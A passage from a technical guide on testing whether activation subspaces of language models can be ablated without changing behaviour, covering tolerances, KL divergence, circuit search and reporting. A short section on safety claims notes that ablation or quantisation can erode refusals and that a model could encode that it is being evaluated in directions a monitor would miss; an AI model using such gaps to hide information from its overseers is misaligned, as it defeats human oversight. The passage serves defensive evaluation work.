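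Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that the definition also covers explanations most people would accept. They attribute the examples in real models to how Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated their directions. The small network supports part of the objection, because rotating its hidden units makes the diagonal the direction that transmits x, as Makelov and colleagues point out. But an edit has the same effect however we describe it. Editing only the direction in GPT-2's MLP layer changes the answer, though this is still poor evidence that the model normally stores the order of the names there.

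This makes it unsafe to label directions as ignorable one at a time. In the small network, replacing the first two units, separately or together, with values from any other input leaves the output unchanged. The plane they span is therefore ignorable, even though the diagonal within it is not. Conversely, with redundancy or thresholds, directions that are each ignorable alone can span a subspace that the model depends on. Testing a single direction measures the effect of one edit to an otherwise intact model, so researchers cannot combine such results to determine whether a subspace is ignorable.

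### Requiring that every combination be removable

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* avoids single labels by setting a requirement for all combinations. It applies this to the weight components described earlier, whose sum approximates each of the small model's 24 weight matrices:

W ≈ Σ u vᵀ

Each component reads one direction, v, and writes one direction, u. There are 38,912 of them, plus a small remainder for each matrix. A second network estimates each component's importance g, from 0 to 1, at each token position. The test then multiplies the component by

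m = g + (1 − g)r

The number r ranges from 0 to 1. A component with an importance of 1 always stays intact, while one with an importance of 0 can be left intact or partly or completely removed, depending on r. The output should stay the same for every choice of r. During training, the method reduces the KL divergence from the original model, both for random values of r and for values chosen by gradient search to increase that divergence as much as possible.

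The paper explains the need for this standard with a decomposition that is obviously wrong. It has one component for each text in a dataset. Each component reproduces the model's output on its own text and counts as unimportant on every other text. Removing all the unimportant components together leaves the output unchanged, even though the decomposition is only a lookup table. Leaving some of them in place ruins the output, so the stricter test rejects the decomposition. Researchers can also combine explanations that pass the stricter test. If one set of components explains the output on one text and another set explains the output on a second text, the two sets together should work on both.

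The actual decomposition passes much more easily with random removals than with the worst ones. Random values of r raised the loss by only 0.13 nats. The table shows the KL divergence for values of r found by searching for damaging removals, using a batch of 128 texts of 512 tokens each.

| Steps of the search | KL divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 nats |
| 40 | 1.35 nats |
| 80 | 3.84 nats |
| 160 | 25.3 nats |
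| 320 | 40.2 nats |

A model that gave all 50,277 tokens equal probability would diverge from the original by at most 10.8 nats. Although the search altered only what the method had estimated to be unimportant, by 160 steps the altered model is much worse than this uniform model. It gives almost no probability to tokens that were likely under the original.

The paper nevertheless argues that requiring complete robustness would be too strict, partly because models may contain many inactive circuits that each add a little noise. Suppose 10,000 unneeded components each raise or lower a logit by 0.01 at random. Their combined effect is usually about 1 logit, and removing a random subset changes the logit by about 0.6. But a search that removes only the components with negative effects changes it by about 50. A correct decomposition could fail in this way, so a gap between random and worst-case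 removals does not show that the decomposition is wrong.

This is a good argument against choosing the removals separately for each text, and the paper's test already avoids that by using the same r for all 128 texts. In the example, if the noise were independent across the batch's 65,536 token positions, the best shared choice would change the logit by at most about 1.4 on average, barely more than removing every component. Independent noise therefore can't explain a divergence of 25 nats. The components' effects may be correlated between texts, or changes in early layers may push later ones far outside their normal range. Applying the same removals to new texts would show whether the search found a general flaw or only removals that work on this batch. The paper lists the weak robustness as a limitation and predicts that better methods can improve it.

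It also argues that researchers should ask which removals they might realistically make, and on which texts. Someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology would remove the components that matter in biology texts, and this set is very unlikely to be the one whose removal does the most damage on unrelated texts. Even if it were, the damage might affect only a few inputs.

That reasoning holds when people choose edits for their meaning, but it is weaker when an optimiser finds them. Gradient descent found the misleading direction in GPT-2's MLP layer, and it could also find a rare and damaging combination of components during fine-tuning or steering. The practical argument also can't show that the components play no part in the computation. The paper acknowledges this, and calls an explanation that leaves out such inactive circuits mostly but not completely faithful.

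If the same standard applied to an activation subspace, the output would have to stay within the tolerance after any combination of its directions was removed, fully or partly. Twenty directions have about a million combinations of full removals, so in a larger subspace a researcher has to sample combinations or search for bad ones. The result also depends on the choice of axes. In the network with three hidden units, every combination of removals along the first two units passes, and only an edit along the diagonal reveals the dormant pathway. A search that finds no damage is weaker evidence if it was short, so a researcher who reports one should state how many steps it took.

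## Setting the tolerance

A tolerance is hard to choose because measured effects rarely fall into two groups, one clear and one almost zero, with a gap between them where any tolerance would give the same verdict. In the Transformer Circuits Thread's study of a one-layer model, the effects of single weights spread continuously over many orders of magnitude. Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, searched five Pythia models for the connections the models need to copy a sequence of words. Changing the threshold by a factor of 2.5 changed the number of connections they kept by a factor of two to three. The number would hardly have changed if there had been a gap at that point.

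The tolerance therefore has to come from a comparison with some other change to the model, or from the purpose of the test.

### Repeated runs and quantised copies

Two runs of the same model on the same text usually give slightly different probabilities. The order in which a GPU adds numbers affects rounding, and that order depends on the hardware, the code and the batch size. A quantised copy differs more from the original, but many people use 8-bit and 4-bit copies every day. Yang and colleagues measured both kinds of difference in Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on Wikipedia text. The first four rows of the table compare runs with identical weights and the same number format.

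| Change | Average KL divergence | Other effect |
|---|---|---|
| Token by token instead of all at once, FP32 | 0.00000000008 nats | No top tokens changed |
| The same in FP16 | 0.00002 nats | 0.3% of top tokens changed |
| The same in BF16 | 0.0011 nats | 1.9% of top tokens changed |
| Different attention code, BF16 | 0.039 nats | 8.0% of top tokens changed |
| 8-bit copies (two methods) | 0.0004 and 0.0018 nats | Perplexity of 11.67 and 11.68, up from 11.66 |
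| 4-bit copies (three methods) | 0.10 to 0.16 nats | Perplexity of 12.7 to 13.3 |
| 3-bit copy | 0.99 nats | Perplexity of 31.1 |

On this scale, a tolerance of 0.01 nats is about nine times the difference between two BF16 runs and a tenth of the divergence of the best 4-bit copy. Yang and colleagues also rounded the weights to 7 and 6 bits, which gave divergences of 0.006 and 0.031 nats, on either side of this tolerance.

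With Felicio's measurements, we can convert these figures into the share of positions where the top token changes. That share is roughly the square root of the average KL divergence times a factor between 0.13 and 0.57, which depends on the model and the text. The top token therefore changes at about 1% to 6% of positions at 0.01 nats and about 4% to 18% at 0.1 nats.

Differences between runs can grow over a long response. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran four models in 12 setups that combined two GPU types, two GPU counts and three batch sizes. The models always chose the most likely token, so in exact arithmetic every setup would have given the same response. In BF16, the accuracy of DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B on a set of competition mathematics problems had a standard deviation of 9 percentage points across the setups, and the length of its responses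 varied by about 9,000 tokens. In FP32, neither varied on these problems. The responses diverged where two tokens were almost tied, and this model's thousands of tokens of reasoning give it many chances to reach such a point. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, which writes much shorter answers, the standard deviation of accuracy in BF16 was 1.7 points.

If people will only ever run a model in BF16, an effect well below 0.001 nats is hard to distinguish from the effect of changing the batch size, so there is little practical reason for the tolerance to exclude it. This argument depends on the ablation's effect being spread out in the same way as rounding errors. An ablation can push the same token in the same direction on every input, or have its whole effect on one input in a thousand. Either can matter even when rounding errors with the same average effect would be harmless. The argument also doesn't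 apply to claims about what the model computes. In FP32, the variation between runs is about ten million times smaller than in BF16, so researchers can use a stricter tolerance by running the test in FP32. The limit is then the rounding error in the KL calculation itself.

Users' acceptance of quantised models is a weaker justification for a tolerance than it first appears. *Accuracy is Not All You Need* showed that many answers can flip while accuracy barely changes, and *The Illusion of Equivalency* (2026) reports the same pattern in formats from 8 bits down to about 4. *One Model, Two Precisions* (2026) cites evidence that 4-bit quantisation does the most harm on inputs where the original model was already unsure. Users accept these changes in exchange for a smaller model, so their acceptance is not evidence that the quantised model behaves like the original. Someone who ablates a subspace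 to explain a model gets no such benefit.

Two changes to a model can also produce the same divergence but different amounts of damage. Felicio compared two ways of deleting weights from Gemma-3-4B, at the same KL divergence of 0.10 nats on mathematics problems and with almost the same share of changed tokens. Deleting the smallest weights lowered accuracy by 33.3 points. Deleting weights with Wanda, which also uses the size of the activations each weight multiplies, raised it by 4.8 points. It is reasonable to describe an ablation as "smaller than the effect of 4-bit quantisation", but this describes only how far the predictions moved.

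### Random subspaces of the same rank

Rounding and quantisation give a scale for the size of an effect, but they can't show whether the chosen subspace is unusual. To test that, the researcher can ablate random subspaces of the same rank at the same layer, using the same kind of replacement. The result depends on the model, the layer and the rank, so there is no standard value.

Comparison with random subspaces of the same rank works poorly as a tolerance. Ten random directions out of 4,096 hold on average about 0.24% of an activation's squared length, so ablating them (with zeros) moves the activation by only about 5% of its length. Most such subspaces will have little effect, so matching them shows little about the chosen subspace. Ablating 3,700 random directions destroys most of the activation, so a chosen subspace of that rank could do much less damage than a random one and still ruin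 the model's predictions. The comparison is useful for checking whether the method of choosing directions worked better than chance, but whether the remaining effect is acceptable has to be decided separately.

The chosen subspace may also hold far more or far less of the activation than a random one does. If ablating it has a larger effect, that may be only because the ablation removed more. Comparing the ablation with a random edit of equal length controls for this difference, but there are several ways to draw a random edit, and they can lead to opposite conclusions.

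### Gurnee's autoencoder errors

In 2024, Wes Gurnee replaced activations in GPT-2 small's residual stream with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions of them and, as a baseline, with random points at the same distance from the originals. The reconstructions changed the model's predictions more, with a KL divergence about 2 to 4.5 times as large, depending on the layer. Gurnee called the reconstruction errors pathological and suggested that they are systematic, so the reconstructions might leave out something important to the model.

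Gurnee's random points were isotropic, with every direction equally likely. Real activations vary much more along some directions than others, and an isotropic edit puts most of its length into the many directions along which they hardly vary. To account for this, Lee and Heimersheim (2024), in *Investigating Sensitive Directions in GPT-2*, generated artificial activations with the same mean and covariance as real ones, took the difference between two of them, and moved the original activation in that direction. They also tried the difference between two real activations from unrelated texts. At equal length, both edits generally came much closer to the autoencoder's KL divergence than isotropic edits did. The match was nearly exact at layer 6, but its closeness varied considerably between layers.

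An example with 100 directions shows how much baselines can differ. Suppose activations have a standard deviation of 10 along four directions and 1 along the other 96, and the model's sensitivity vᵀKv is 0.01 along each of the four and 0.001 along each of the rest, with no cross terms. An isotropic edit of length 10 has an average squared component of 1 along every direction, so it causes about ½ × (4 × 0.01 + 96 × 0.001) = 0.068 nats. An edit of the same length whose covariance is proportional to that of the activations has, on average, 81% of its squared length in the four sensitive directions and causes about 0.41 nats. An autoencoder error of length 10 that causes 0.2 nats is therefore about three times as harmful as the isotropic baseline and about half as harmful as the covariance-matched baseline.

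Lee and Heimersheim also found a fault in a baseline from the earlier work on activation plateaus. That work moved one activation towards another, so the edit was the second activation minus the first. This edit removes part of the original activation, and it had a larger effect than the difference between two unrelated activations. Without the subtraction, real and artificial activations gave almost the same results, so the subtraction had caused most of the apparent difference between them. The same caution applies to *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2* (2024), which reports that GPT-2 is more sensitive to edits towards activations the model itself generated than to edits in random directions.

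The autoencoder's errors still change the predictions as much as Gurnee measured, but the new baseline suggests a different reason. At layer 6, they do about as much damage as one would expect from errors of the same size that vary along the same directions as the activations, so there is less need to suppose that the autoencoder is missing something special. The errors are clearly not random in direction. According to *Decomposing the Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, a linear function of the original activation can predict about half of the error vector.

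Unlike an autoencoder error, an ablation subtracts part of the original activation by design. Lee and Heimersheim's baseline leaves that subtraction out, so it could make an ordinary ablation look unusually harmful. For a closer comparison, the researcher can build random subspaces from random combinations of the directions along which activations vary, then ablate those that remove about the same average length as the chosen subspace. Any remaining difference in KL divergence then depends mainly on which part of the activation the ablation removed.

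### Thresholds for each step of a search

Automated searches often apply a tolerance to each component separately. The best-known example is ACDC, which Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, designed to find circuits. ACDC treats the model as a graph whose connections carry the output of one attention head or MLP block to another. It starts at the output and works backwards. At each connection it substitutes the value from a corrupted prompt, and it removes the connection permanently if

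KL(after) − KL(before) < τ

Both terms measure how far the model, with all earlier removals still in place, diverges from the full model. The threshold τ therefore limits how much each removal can add to the divergence, but sets no fixed limit on the total.

Makou and colleagues' results show how far the total can rise. They ran ACDC on Pythia models, choosing a threshold for each model, then measured the KL divergence of each finished circuit on separate prompts.

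| Model | Connections | Share kept | Threshold per step | KL of the circuit | KL divided by threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 1,324 | 32.9% | 0.00158 nats | 0.24 nats | 150 |
| Pythia-160M | 11,467 | 12.2% | 0.00063 nats | 0.28 nats | 440 |
| Pythia-410M | 80,581 | 4.3% | 0.00025 nats | 0.29 nats | 1,200 |
| Pythia-1B | 10,009 | 9.4% | 0.00158 nats | 0.48 nats | 300 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 80,581 | 2.6% | 0.00063 nats | 0.50 nats | 790 |

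Pythia-410M had the strictest threshold, 0.00025 nats, but not the smallest total divergence, because it has many more connections than most of the other models. Its circuit's divergence is about twice that of a good 4-bit copy of Qwen, so a reader who saw only the threshold might wrongly conclude that the circuit reproduces the model almost perfectly.

ACDC's rule guarantees that the total divergence on the search prompts is less than mτ after m removals, because the divergence starts at zero and each removal adds less than τ. This is stronger than what separate tests of single directions provide, because those tests leave out interactions. But the guarantee is too loose to be useful when m is large. For the roughly 77,000 connections removed from Pythia-410M, the bound is 19 nats. Guaranteeing a total of 0.01 nats would require a threshold of about 0.00000013 nats, a range where standard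 KL code is unreliable.

A signed measure can make the drift worse, because removals can push the result up as well as down. Conmy and colleagues tried an early version of ACDC that maximised the logit difference on the task with two names. The full model's logit difference was 3.55, but the circuit's ranged from 1.5 to 5.0 during a single run.

The threshold also affects which components appear in the explanation. GPT-2 small's negative name movers, the heads that lower the logit of the correct name, appeared in ACDC's circuits only at very small thresholds, even when the search used the KL divergence. When many connections have effects close to the threshold, small differences in the prompts can determine which ones the search keeps. Makou and colleagues extracted 75 circuits and found that circuits from different sets of words had different connections but worked almost equally well on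 one another's prompts.

### From a joint limit to a curve

It is safer to decide first how much divergence the whole ablation may cause, and then find how many directions fit within that limit. A search like ACDC needs only a small change to do this: it can compare the total divergence, rather than the increase at each step, with the joint limit and keep any connection whose removal would exceed it. Makou and colleagues print their removal rule in this form, but the totals in the table show that their search must have limited the increase at each step, as Conmy and colleagues' does.

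A limit on the total makes the order of removal more important, because the components the search visits first can use up the whole allowance. ACDC visits late layers before early ones, so it might remove a few moderately important late connections and then have to keep thousands of trivial early ones. Ranking the candidates by estimated effect and removing the weakest first largely avoids this problem. The ranking can be rough, since the joint ablation will test the result. If a search needs a threshold for single directions, the n and n² rules give the range to consider, but the threshold should only determine which directions to try.

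The same ranking can produce a curve instead of a single result. The researcher ablates the weakest 1% of directions together, then the weakest 2%, 5%, 10% and so on, and records each effect on inputs not used for the ranking. A reader who would have chosen a tolerance of 0.001 or 0.1 nats can then find the matching number of directions, which a single point such as "300 directions at 0.01 nats" doesn't show. Conmy and colleagues plotted the KL divergence of their circuits against the number of connections so that they could compare search methods without choosing a single threshold.

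The slope of the curve also shows how sensitive the ignorable rank is to the tolerance. If raising the tolerance from 0.01 to 0.02 nats increases the rank from 300 to 310, the choice between the two tolerances hardly matters. If the rank increases to 900, the figure of 300 reflects the tolerance more than the model, and any headline claim based on it should give the range. Plotting the random baseline on the same axes shows at which ranks the chosen directions are better than chance.

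Even with a curve, researchers need to choose the tolerance in advance. Otherwise, they can always pick one that makes the result look good, such as a value just above a convenient bend.

### Matching strictness to purpose

When the aim is to explain one behaviour, the tolerance only has to be small compared with the size of that behaviour. On the task with two names, GPT-2 small prefers the right name by about 3.5 logits on average, which makes it about 33 times as likely as the wrong one. With a tolerance of a tenth of that preference, or 0.35 logits in either direction, the right name would still be between 23 and 47 times as likely. A description of how the model chooses between the names can ignore a change of that size without losing much, provided that the tolerance holds on individual prompts as well as on average.

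A larger KL divergence can be acceptable here too. In Makou and colleagues' three largest models, the circuits kept 79% to 99% of the full model's accuracy at copying, despite divergences of 0.29 to 0.50 nats. These circuits are reasonable evidence about how the models copy, but poor evidence that the removed connections do nothing, since the rest of the output distribution changed considerably.

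An engineer who wants to compress a model should set the tolerance by comparing other ways to save the same amount of memory. In Thrash and colleagues' experiments, deleting a tenth of the residual stream's dimensions, which saves roughly a tenth of the weights, produced a divergence of 0.17 to 0.44 nats. In Felicio's, rounding the weights to 4 bits, which saves about three quarters of the memory of a 16-bit model, produced a median divergence of 0.108 nats, though it reached 0.75 in some models. The two studies used different models and texts, so the comparison is only a rough guide, but it suggests that deleting dimensions would be hard to justify as a way to save memory. A divergence of 0.2 nats might still be worth accepting if the deletion halved the size of a model that was already quantised.

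Equal KL divergences can have very different effects on accuracy, so the KL limit should come with a limit on accuracy loss on the tasks the compressed model will perform. When other software depends on exact agreement with the original model, as in speculative decoding, it is more useful to limit the share of changed tokens.

**Claiming that nothing relevant to safety lies in the discarded part.** None of the comparisons above can justify a tolerance for this claim. Suppose a model refuses a dangerous request 99.9% of the time, and an ablation lowers this to 99%. If we treat refusing and complying as the only outcomes, the KL divergence is 0.0067 nats. That is within a tolerance of 0.01 nats and less than a tenth of the divergence of a typical 4-bit copy, yet the model now complies ten times as often. The popularity of quantised models is not reassuring either, because *Accuracy is Not Enough*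 (2026) cites evidence that quantisation can destroy a model's safety training while leaving its accuracy and perplexity almost unchanged.

A test of a claim about safety should measure the probability of unsafe responses directly and limit how many times more likely they become. It should use prompts that invite unsafe behaviour, including ones that people or software have optimised to get past refusals, and apply the limit to each prompt instead of the average. As a screen, a KL limit of 0.0002 nats on the first token would guarantee that the probability of starting with a refusal changes by no more than one percentage point. This KL limit is well below the variation between two BF16 runs, so the researcher would have to use FP32.

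Even a test this strict only measures how the discarded part affects outputs on the tested prompts, so it cannot establish what information that part contains. A model could represent that a request is dangerous, or that someone is evaluating the model, along directions that do not affect its answers to those prompts. A monitor that read only the remaining directions could then miss that information, even though the ablation had changed nothing. Checking for it requires probes trained on the discarded part, however strict the output tolerance is.

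## Carrying out the test and reporting it

The tolerance depends on the purpose of the test, so a researcher has to write down the claim before measuring anything. The same few directions can be ignorable under one claim and not under another. In *Logical subspace in LLMs*, Kean and Boix-Adsera (2026) kept two of the 4,096 dimensions at layer 22 of Qwen3-8B and one of the 3,840 at layer 21 of Gemma-4-12B, and replaced everything else with its mean. Averaged over the two models, accuracy at judging whether short arguments were valid stayed at 99%, so almost the whole activation is ignorable for a claim about these arguments. It is not ignorable for a claim about ordinary text, where predictions changed greatly. When they removed only those one or two dimensions, predictions on ordinary text hardly changed, so these dimensions are ignorable for a claim about ordinary text, but accuracy on the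 arguments fell to 51%, about the same as guessing.

### The order of work

1. State the claim, including the model, the layer, the token positions, the behaviour and the kind of input.
2. Collect the inputs and split them into a search set and a test set. Fix the replacement value, using texts from neither set.
3. Choose an output measure that matches the claim, a rule for combining inputs, and a joint limit for the whole candidate.
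4. Find a candidate subspace using only the search set.
5. Ablate the whole candidate at once on the test set, and do the same with random subspaces for comparison.
6. Ablate random parts of the candidate, then parts chosen to do as much damage as possible.
7. Read the test inputs on which the output changed most.

The split in step 2 should keep related inputs together. Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Manifold*, split their data by question, so no paraphrase of a search question could appear in the test set. The test set should also be as varied as the inputs the claim covers. Kean and Boix-Adsera used three test sets: new content in sentence patterns from the search, new sentence patterns, and made-up words. Accuracy with only the kept dimensions was 99%, 96% and 96%, respectively. The first result alone would have supported only a claim about sentence patterns used in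 the search.

### Finding a candidate

The simplest search ablates one direction at a time and collects those with the smallest effects. Roh, Cho and Kim (2026), in *Embracing Anisotropy*, measured these effects by zeroing each coordinate of the residual stream at every layer after the embedding. In Qwen3-8B, zeroing the most damaging coordinate for each exam subject cut average accuracy from 73% to 22%, but zeroing the 100th most damaging cut it by only 1.3 points. Nearly all of the 4,096 coordinates therefore look negligible individually.

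Treating all of these coordinates as ignorable would be risky even apart from their joint effects. Roh and colleagues measured accuracy on 50 questions per subject, so one answer changes accuracy by 2 percentage points and smaller effects go undetected. A search over coordinates can also miss ignorable directions. If later layers depend only on the sum of two coordinates, they ignore the difference between them, but ablating either coordinate alone changes the sum, so neither looks ignorable.

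To find directions that don't line up with the coordinates, the researcher can average the pullback Fisher operator K over the search inputs and take the eigenvectors with the smallest eigenvalues. With few inputs, however, many eigenvalues are zero only because there is too little data. *Fisher-IRG* (Tanvir and Zhong, 2026) estimates the operator from the gradients of the q most likely outputs on each of n inputs, so its rank is at most nq. With 50 inputs and 20 outputs each, at least 3,096 directions in a 4,096-dimensional stream have an estimated sensitivity of exactly zero, regardless of how the model uses them.

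Bell (2026), in *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle*, found that removing eigenvectors with low eigenvalues can greatly change a model's output. Bell estimated a similar operator from one gradient on each of 200 texts. In three models with 7 to 14 billion parameters, the top 128 eigenvectors accounted for over 99% of the estimated sensitivity. Yet zeroing the rest at a middle layer caused a KL divergence of 5 to 10 nats, while zeroing the top 128 caused 0.06 to 0.20 nats.

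The small sample may be part of the problem, because estimates from separate halves of the data gave different subspaces. But in TinyLlama and Phi-2, for which Bell used 2,000 texts, zeroing the supposedly insensitive directions still did more than 50 times as much damage as zeroing the sensitive ones. Bell notes that the small-change formula does not cover such large edits. In GPT-2 models, by contrast, zeroing the top 128 directions did about twice as much damage as zeroing the rest.

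Training a projection avoids the small-change formula, because every training step measures a full ablation. Kean and Boix-Adsera train the k directions to keep, the columns of U, by minimising the KL divergence between the original predictions and those from the edited activation

h′ = μ + UUᵀ(h − μ)

where μ is the mean activation over a separate set of texts. All directions perpendicular to U form the candidate.

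Training can fail even when a good solution exists. At layer 6 of Qwen3-8B, training stalled at a divergence of about 0.67 nats, close to the log 2 that results when a confident choice between two answers becomes an even split. A single coordinate held 99.98% of the variance. When Kean and Boix-Adsera fixed two coordinates as part of the kept subspace and trained only its other directions, the divergence fell to 0.0034 nats at the same total rank. A failed search is therefore weak evidence that the model needs the discarded directions, and the smallest rank found is only an upper bound on the number of dimensions the model needs.

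The models had to answer 1 for a valid argument and 2 for an invalid one, so training can also succeed by finding directions that control which digit the model writes, whatever the question. This evidently happened at the last layer tested in Qwen3-8B, where removing the two trained directions cut accuracy on general-knowledge questions to 0% when the options were labelled 1 and 2, but had no effect when the same options were labelled A and B. The training objective also covers only complete removal, so it does not prevent damage from removing part of the candidate.

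Distributed alignment search (DAS) is a related method, but it looks for directions that can change the output. It copies part of an activation from a run on one input into a run on another, and trains the copied directions so that the output changes to match the first input. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) describes versions of DAS that reserve the remaining dimensions for activity that should not affect behaviour. However, finding directions that can change the output does not show that the model ignores the rest.

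A large effect from copying a few directions does not show that a model can ignore the rest. In *Whose Effect Is It?*, Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) tested Qwen2.5-0.5B on movie reviews and found that copying one trained direction of the final activation moved the answer 2.98 times as far as copying the whole activation. They prove that, for small changes, the effects of perpendicular parts add up to the effect of the whole. By that rule, copying only the remaining directions would move the answer about twice as far as copying the whole activation, but the opposite way, so the remaining directions are far from ignorable. Most of the excess comes from the usual training objective, which keeps rewarding larger effects. The same caution applies to Cho and colleagues' finding that at most five dimensions are enough to flip a model's prediction about whether an answer is correct.

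### Why the test needs fresh inputs

Any search that picks the candidate with the smallest measured effect will tend to understate that effect. Let M(P) be the true average effect of ablating a subspace P, and M̂(P) its average on the search inputs. If the search picks the candidate P̂ with the lowest M̂, then

E[M̂(P̂)] ≤ min M(P) ≤ E[M(P̂)]

where E averages over possible search sets and the minimum is over all the candidates. The first inequality holds because the winner's score can't exceed the score of the truly best candidate, which is correct on average. The second holds because no candidate has a true effect below the minimum.

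For example, suppose 100 candidates each have a true effect of 0.02 nats, and their scores have independent sampling errors with a standard deviation of 0.004 nats. The lowest score will be about 0.01 nats on average, which is half that candidate's true effect.

The bias can be much larger when the search also adjusts the directions. Suppose the search set has 200 inputs, each with one gradient pointing in a random direction in 4,096 dimensions. At least 3,896 dimensions are perpendicular to all 200 gradients, so small changes along them appear to have no effect. But on a new input, about 95% of the gradient's squared length lies in those same dimensions.

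Comparing many methods on one benchmark causes the same problem. Punglia and colleagues tried 37 ways of editing language-related subspaces in Qwen2.5-7B. The best one raised the share of answers that were both correct and in the language of the question from 62.6% to 64.2%. Because they chose this method on the same benchmark, they say the gain needs confirmation on held-out data. They also adjusted their significance tests for the 37 comparisons, but this does not correct the estimated size of the best method's gain.

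When data are scarce, nested cross-validation can replace a single split. Cho and colleagues divided their data into five parts and tested on each in turn, choosing the layer and number of dimensions using only the other four. They estimated a small selection bias, 0.005 for Qwen2-7B and −0.026 for GPT-2-Large, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. But they were choosing only two settings, whereas specifying a 3,000-dimensional subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream takes about 3.3 million numbers, which leaves far more room to fit the search inputs.

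Fresh inputs remove the bias only if the researcher does not use them to improve the candidate. If the researcher revises a failed candidate after seeing the results, the old test set becomes part of the search, and the revised candidate needs a new test set.

### Ablating the whole candidate and its parts

The joint ablation gives one value per test input. The researcher should save all of these values and compute confidence intervals by resampling whole documents or problems. Punglia and colleagues, for instance, kept all eleven translations of a problem together.

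If the claim also covers parts of the candidate subspace, the researcher can start by removing random subspaces within the candidate. This shows the effect of a typical partial removal, but it rarely detects a single harmful direction. In a 3,000-dimensional candidate, a random direction has on average only 1/3,000 of its squared length along any particular direction.

To look for harmful parts of the candidate subspace, the researcher can write a direction in it as v = Ca, where the columns of C are perpendicular unit vectors spanning the candidate and a has length 1. Gradient ascent then adjusts a to increase the KL divergence from ablating v. The effect of the direction it finds needs to be measured on separate inputs too, but here the bias from reusing inputs is upward rather than downward, because the search picks the largest effect. Tanyel and Ayvaz ran a similar search on training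 pairs and measured the direction it found on test pairs.

A search for the worst part of a subspace will usually find one with some effect. Across six models, Tanyel and Ayvaz identified 4,630 combinations of task, layer and word position where copying the whole activation did not clearly move the answer the expected way. At 4,300 of them, copying only the part along a direction found by distributed alignment search (DAS) did, and it had a significantly larger effect than copying the whole activation. The median effect was only 4% of the effect of changing the entire input, so it makes sense to compare the worst part's effect with a limit fixed in advance rather than with zero.

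When Tanyel and Ayvaz held the attention patterns at their normal values, the total effect at those places fell by 75%, so much of it depended on attention. Repeating an ablation with the attention patterns held fixed can therefore show whether a harmful part works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

If the inputs with the largest divergences have something in common, this could be a coincidence, so the next step is to measure the effect on a fresh sample of such inputs.

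### An invented example

As an example with invented numbers, suppose a researcher wants to show that a model ignores a 3,000-dimensional candidate subspace of a 4,096-dimensional stream when it processes web text. Before the search, the researcher sets a limit of 0.05 nats on the mean KL divergence, both for the whole candidate and for any part of it, and allows at most 1 input in 1,000 to exceed 0.5 nats. The test uses one position from each of 10,000 new documents, plus a set of prompts with two possible answers.

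| Measurement | Result |
|---|---|
| Average logit difference on the two-answer prompts | Down 1% |
| Loss recovered, with mean replacement as the baseline | 99% |
| Mean KL divergence | 0.02 nats |
| 99.9th percentile of the KL divergence | 1.4 nats |
| Mean KL divergence for the worst tested part | 0.3 nats |

The candidate meets the limit on the average change when all of it is removed, but fails the other two limits. At about ten of the 10,000 positions, the output changed by at least 1.4 nats, enough to make the originally likely tokens about a quarter as likely. Removing the worst part alone did 15 times as much damage as removing the whole candidate, so the other parts must normally offset that part's effect.

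| Claim | Do the numbers support it? |
|---|---|
| Removing the whole candidate barely changes the average preference between the two answers. | Yes, on prompts of this kind. A claim about every prompt would need the separate values. |
| Removing the whole candidate costs little predictive skill on web text. | Yes, on average. If the baseline loss is 2.5 nats above the original, the loss rose by 0.025 nats. |
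| The other 1,096 dimensions are enough to keep the mean divergence near 0.02 nats. | Yes, although fewer dimensions, or different ones, might also be enough. |
| The model ignores the candidate on all web text. | No. The predictions changed substantially at about 1 position in 1,000. |
| The model ignores every direction in the candidate. | No. Removing one part caused a divergence of 0.3 nats. |
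| Users would not notice the ablation. | No. At 0.02 nats per token, the divergence over a 500-token response could reach 10 nats, and the model never wrote its own text in the test. |
| The candidate contains nothing relevant to safety. | No. The researcher did not measure unsafe responses or train probes on the candidate. |

The researcher could report the three supported claims as they stand. To pursue the original claim, they could move the harmful directions into the kept subspace and repeat the test on new documents. If the ten worst positions all came from code, a narrower claim about prose might also hold, but it would need its own test.

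### Warning signs

| Sign | Likely cause | Next check |
|---|---|---|
| The mean is low, but a few inputs change greatly. | The subspace matters for a rare kind of input. | Read the worst inputs, then test a fresh sample of that kind. |
| A part does more damage than the whole. | The parts cancel, or the edit activates a dormant pathway. | Ablate the rest of the candidate alone, and repeat with replacement values from real inputs. |
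| The effect is much larger on the test inputs than on the search inputs. | The search fitted its own inputs. | Search again with more inputs, then use a new test set. |
| Training stalls near log 2 at every rank. | The optimiser is stuck. | Restart it with the highest-variance coordinates fixed in the kept subspace. |
| The result changes when the answer labels change. | The directions control the answer format. | Use several sets of labels, or ask for free answers. |
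| One score improves after the ablation. | The model may be doing a different task. | Score every requirement of the task together. |
| Putting the original activation back changes the output. | The two runs use different code or precision. | Match the settings before testing anything else. |

One improvement in Punglia and colleagues' results is misleading. An edit raised accuracy on mathematics problems from 62.8% to 65.8%, but it reduced the share of answers in the language of the question from 99.8% to 80.6%. The share of answers that were both correct and in that language fell by almost nine percentage points.

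Running the search separately on two halves of the search set can show whether the data determine the subspace. But large subspaces overlap heavily by chance. If two 3,000-dimensional subspaces of a 4,096-dimensional stream are chosen at random, a vector in one has on average 73% of its squared length in the other. Comparing the two kept subspaces, which have 1,096 dimensions each, is more informative because their overlap by chance would be only 27%. If the kept subspaces differ, both candidates may still pass the test, but there is little reason to interpret their individual directions.

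### What to report

For another person to repeat the test, the report has to state:

- the claim, the exact version of the model, the layer and the point within it, and the token positions ablated;
- the subspace itself, as a file of basis vectors, because repeating the search may give different directions;
- the search method, its settings and random seeds, and the number of candidates tried, including failures;
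- the replacement value and the texts used to calculate it;
- the source and size of the search and test sets, how the researcher split them, and the rule for choosing positions (Mudarisov and colleagues, for example, chose each position from the second half of the text);
- the exact output measure, including the order of the distributions in the KL divergence, the answer tokens for a logit difference, and the original and baseline losses for loss recovered;
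- the joint limit, any limit for parts, the rule for combining inputs, and whether the researcher fixed them before the test;
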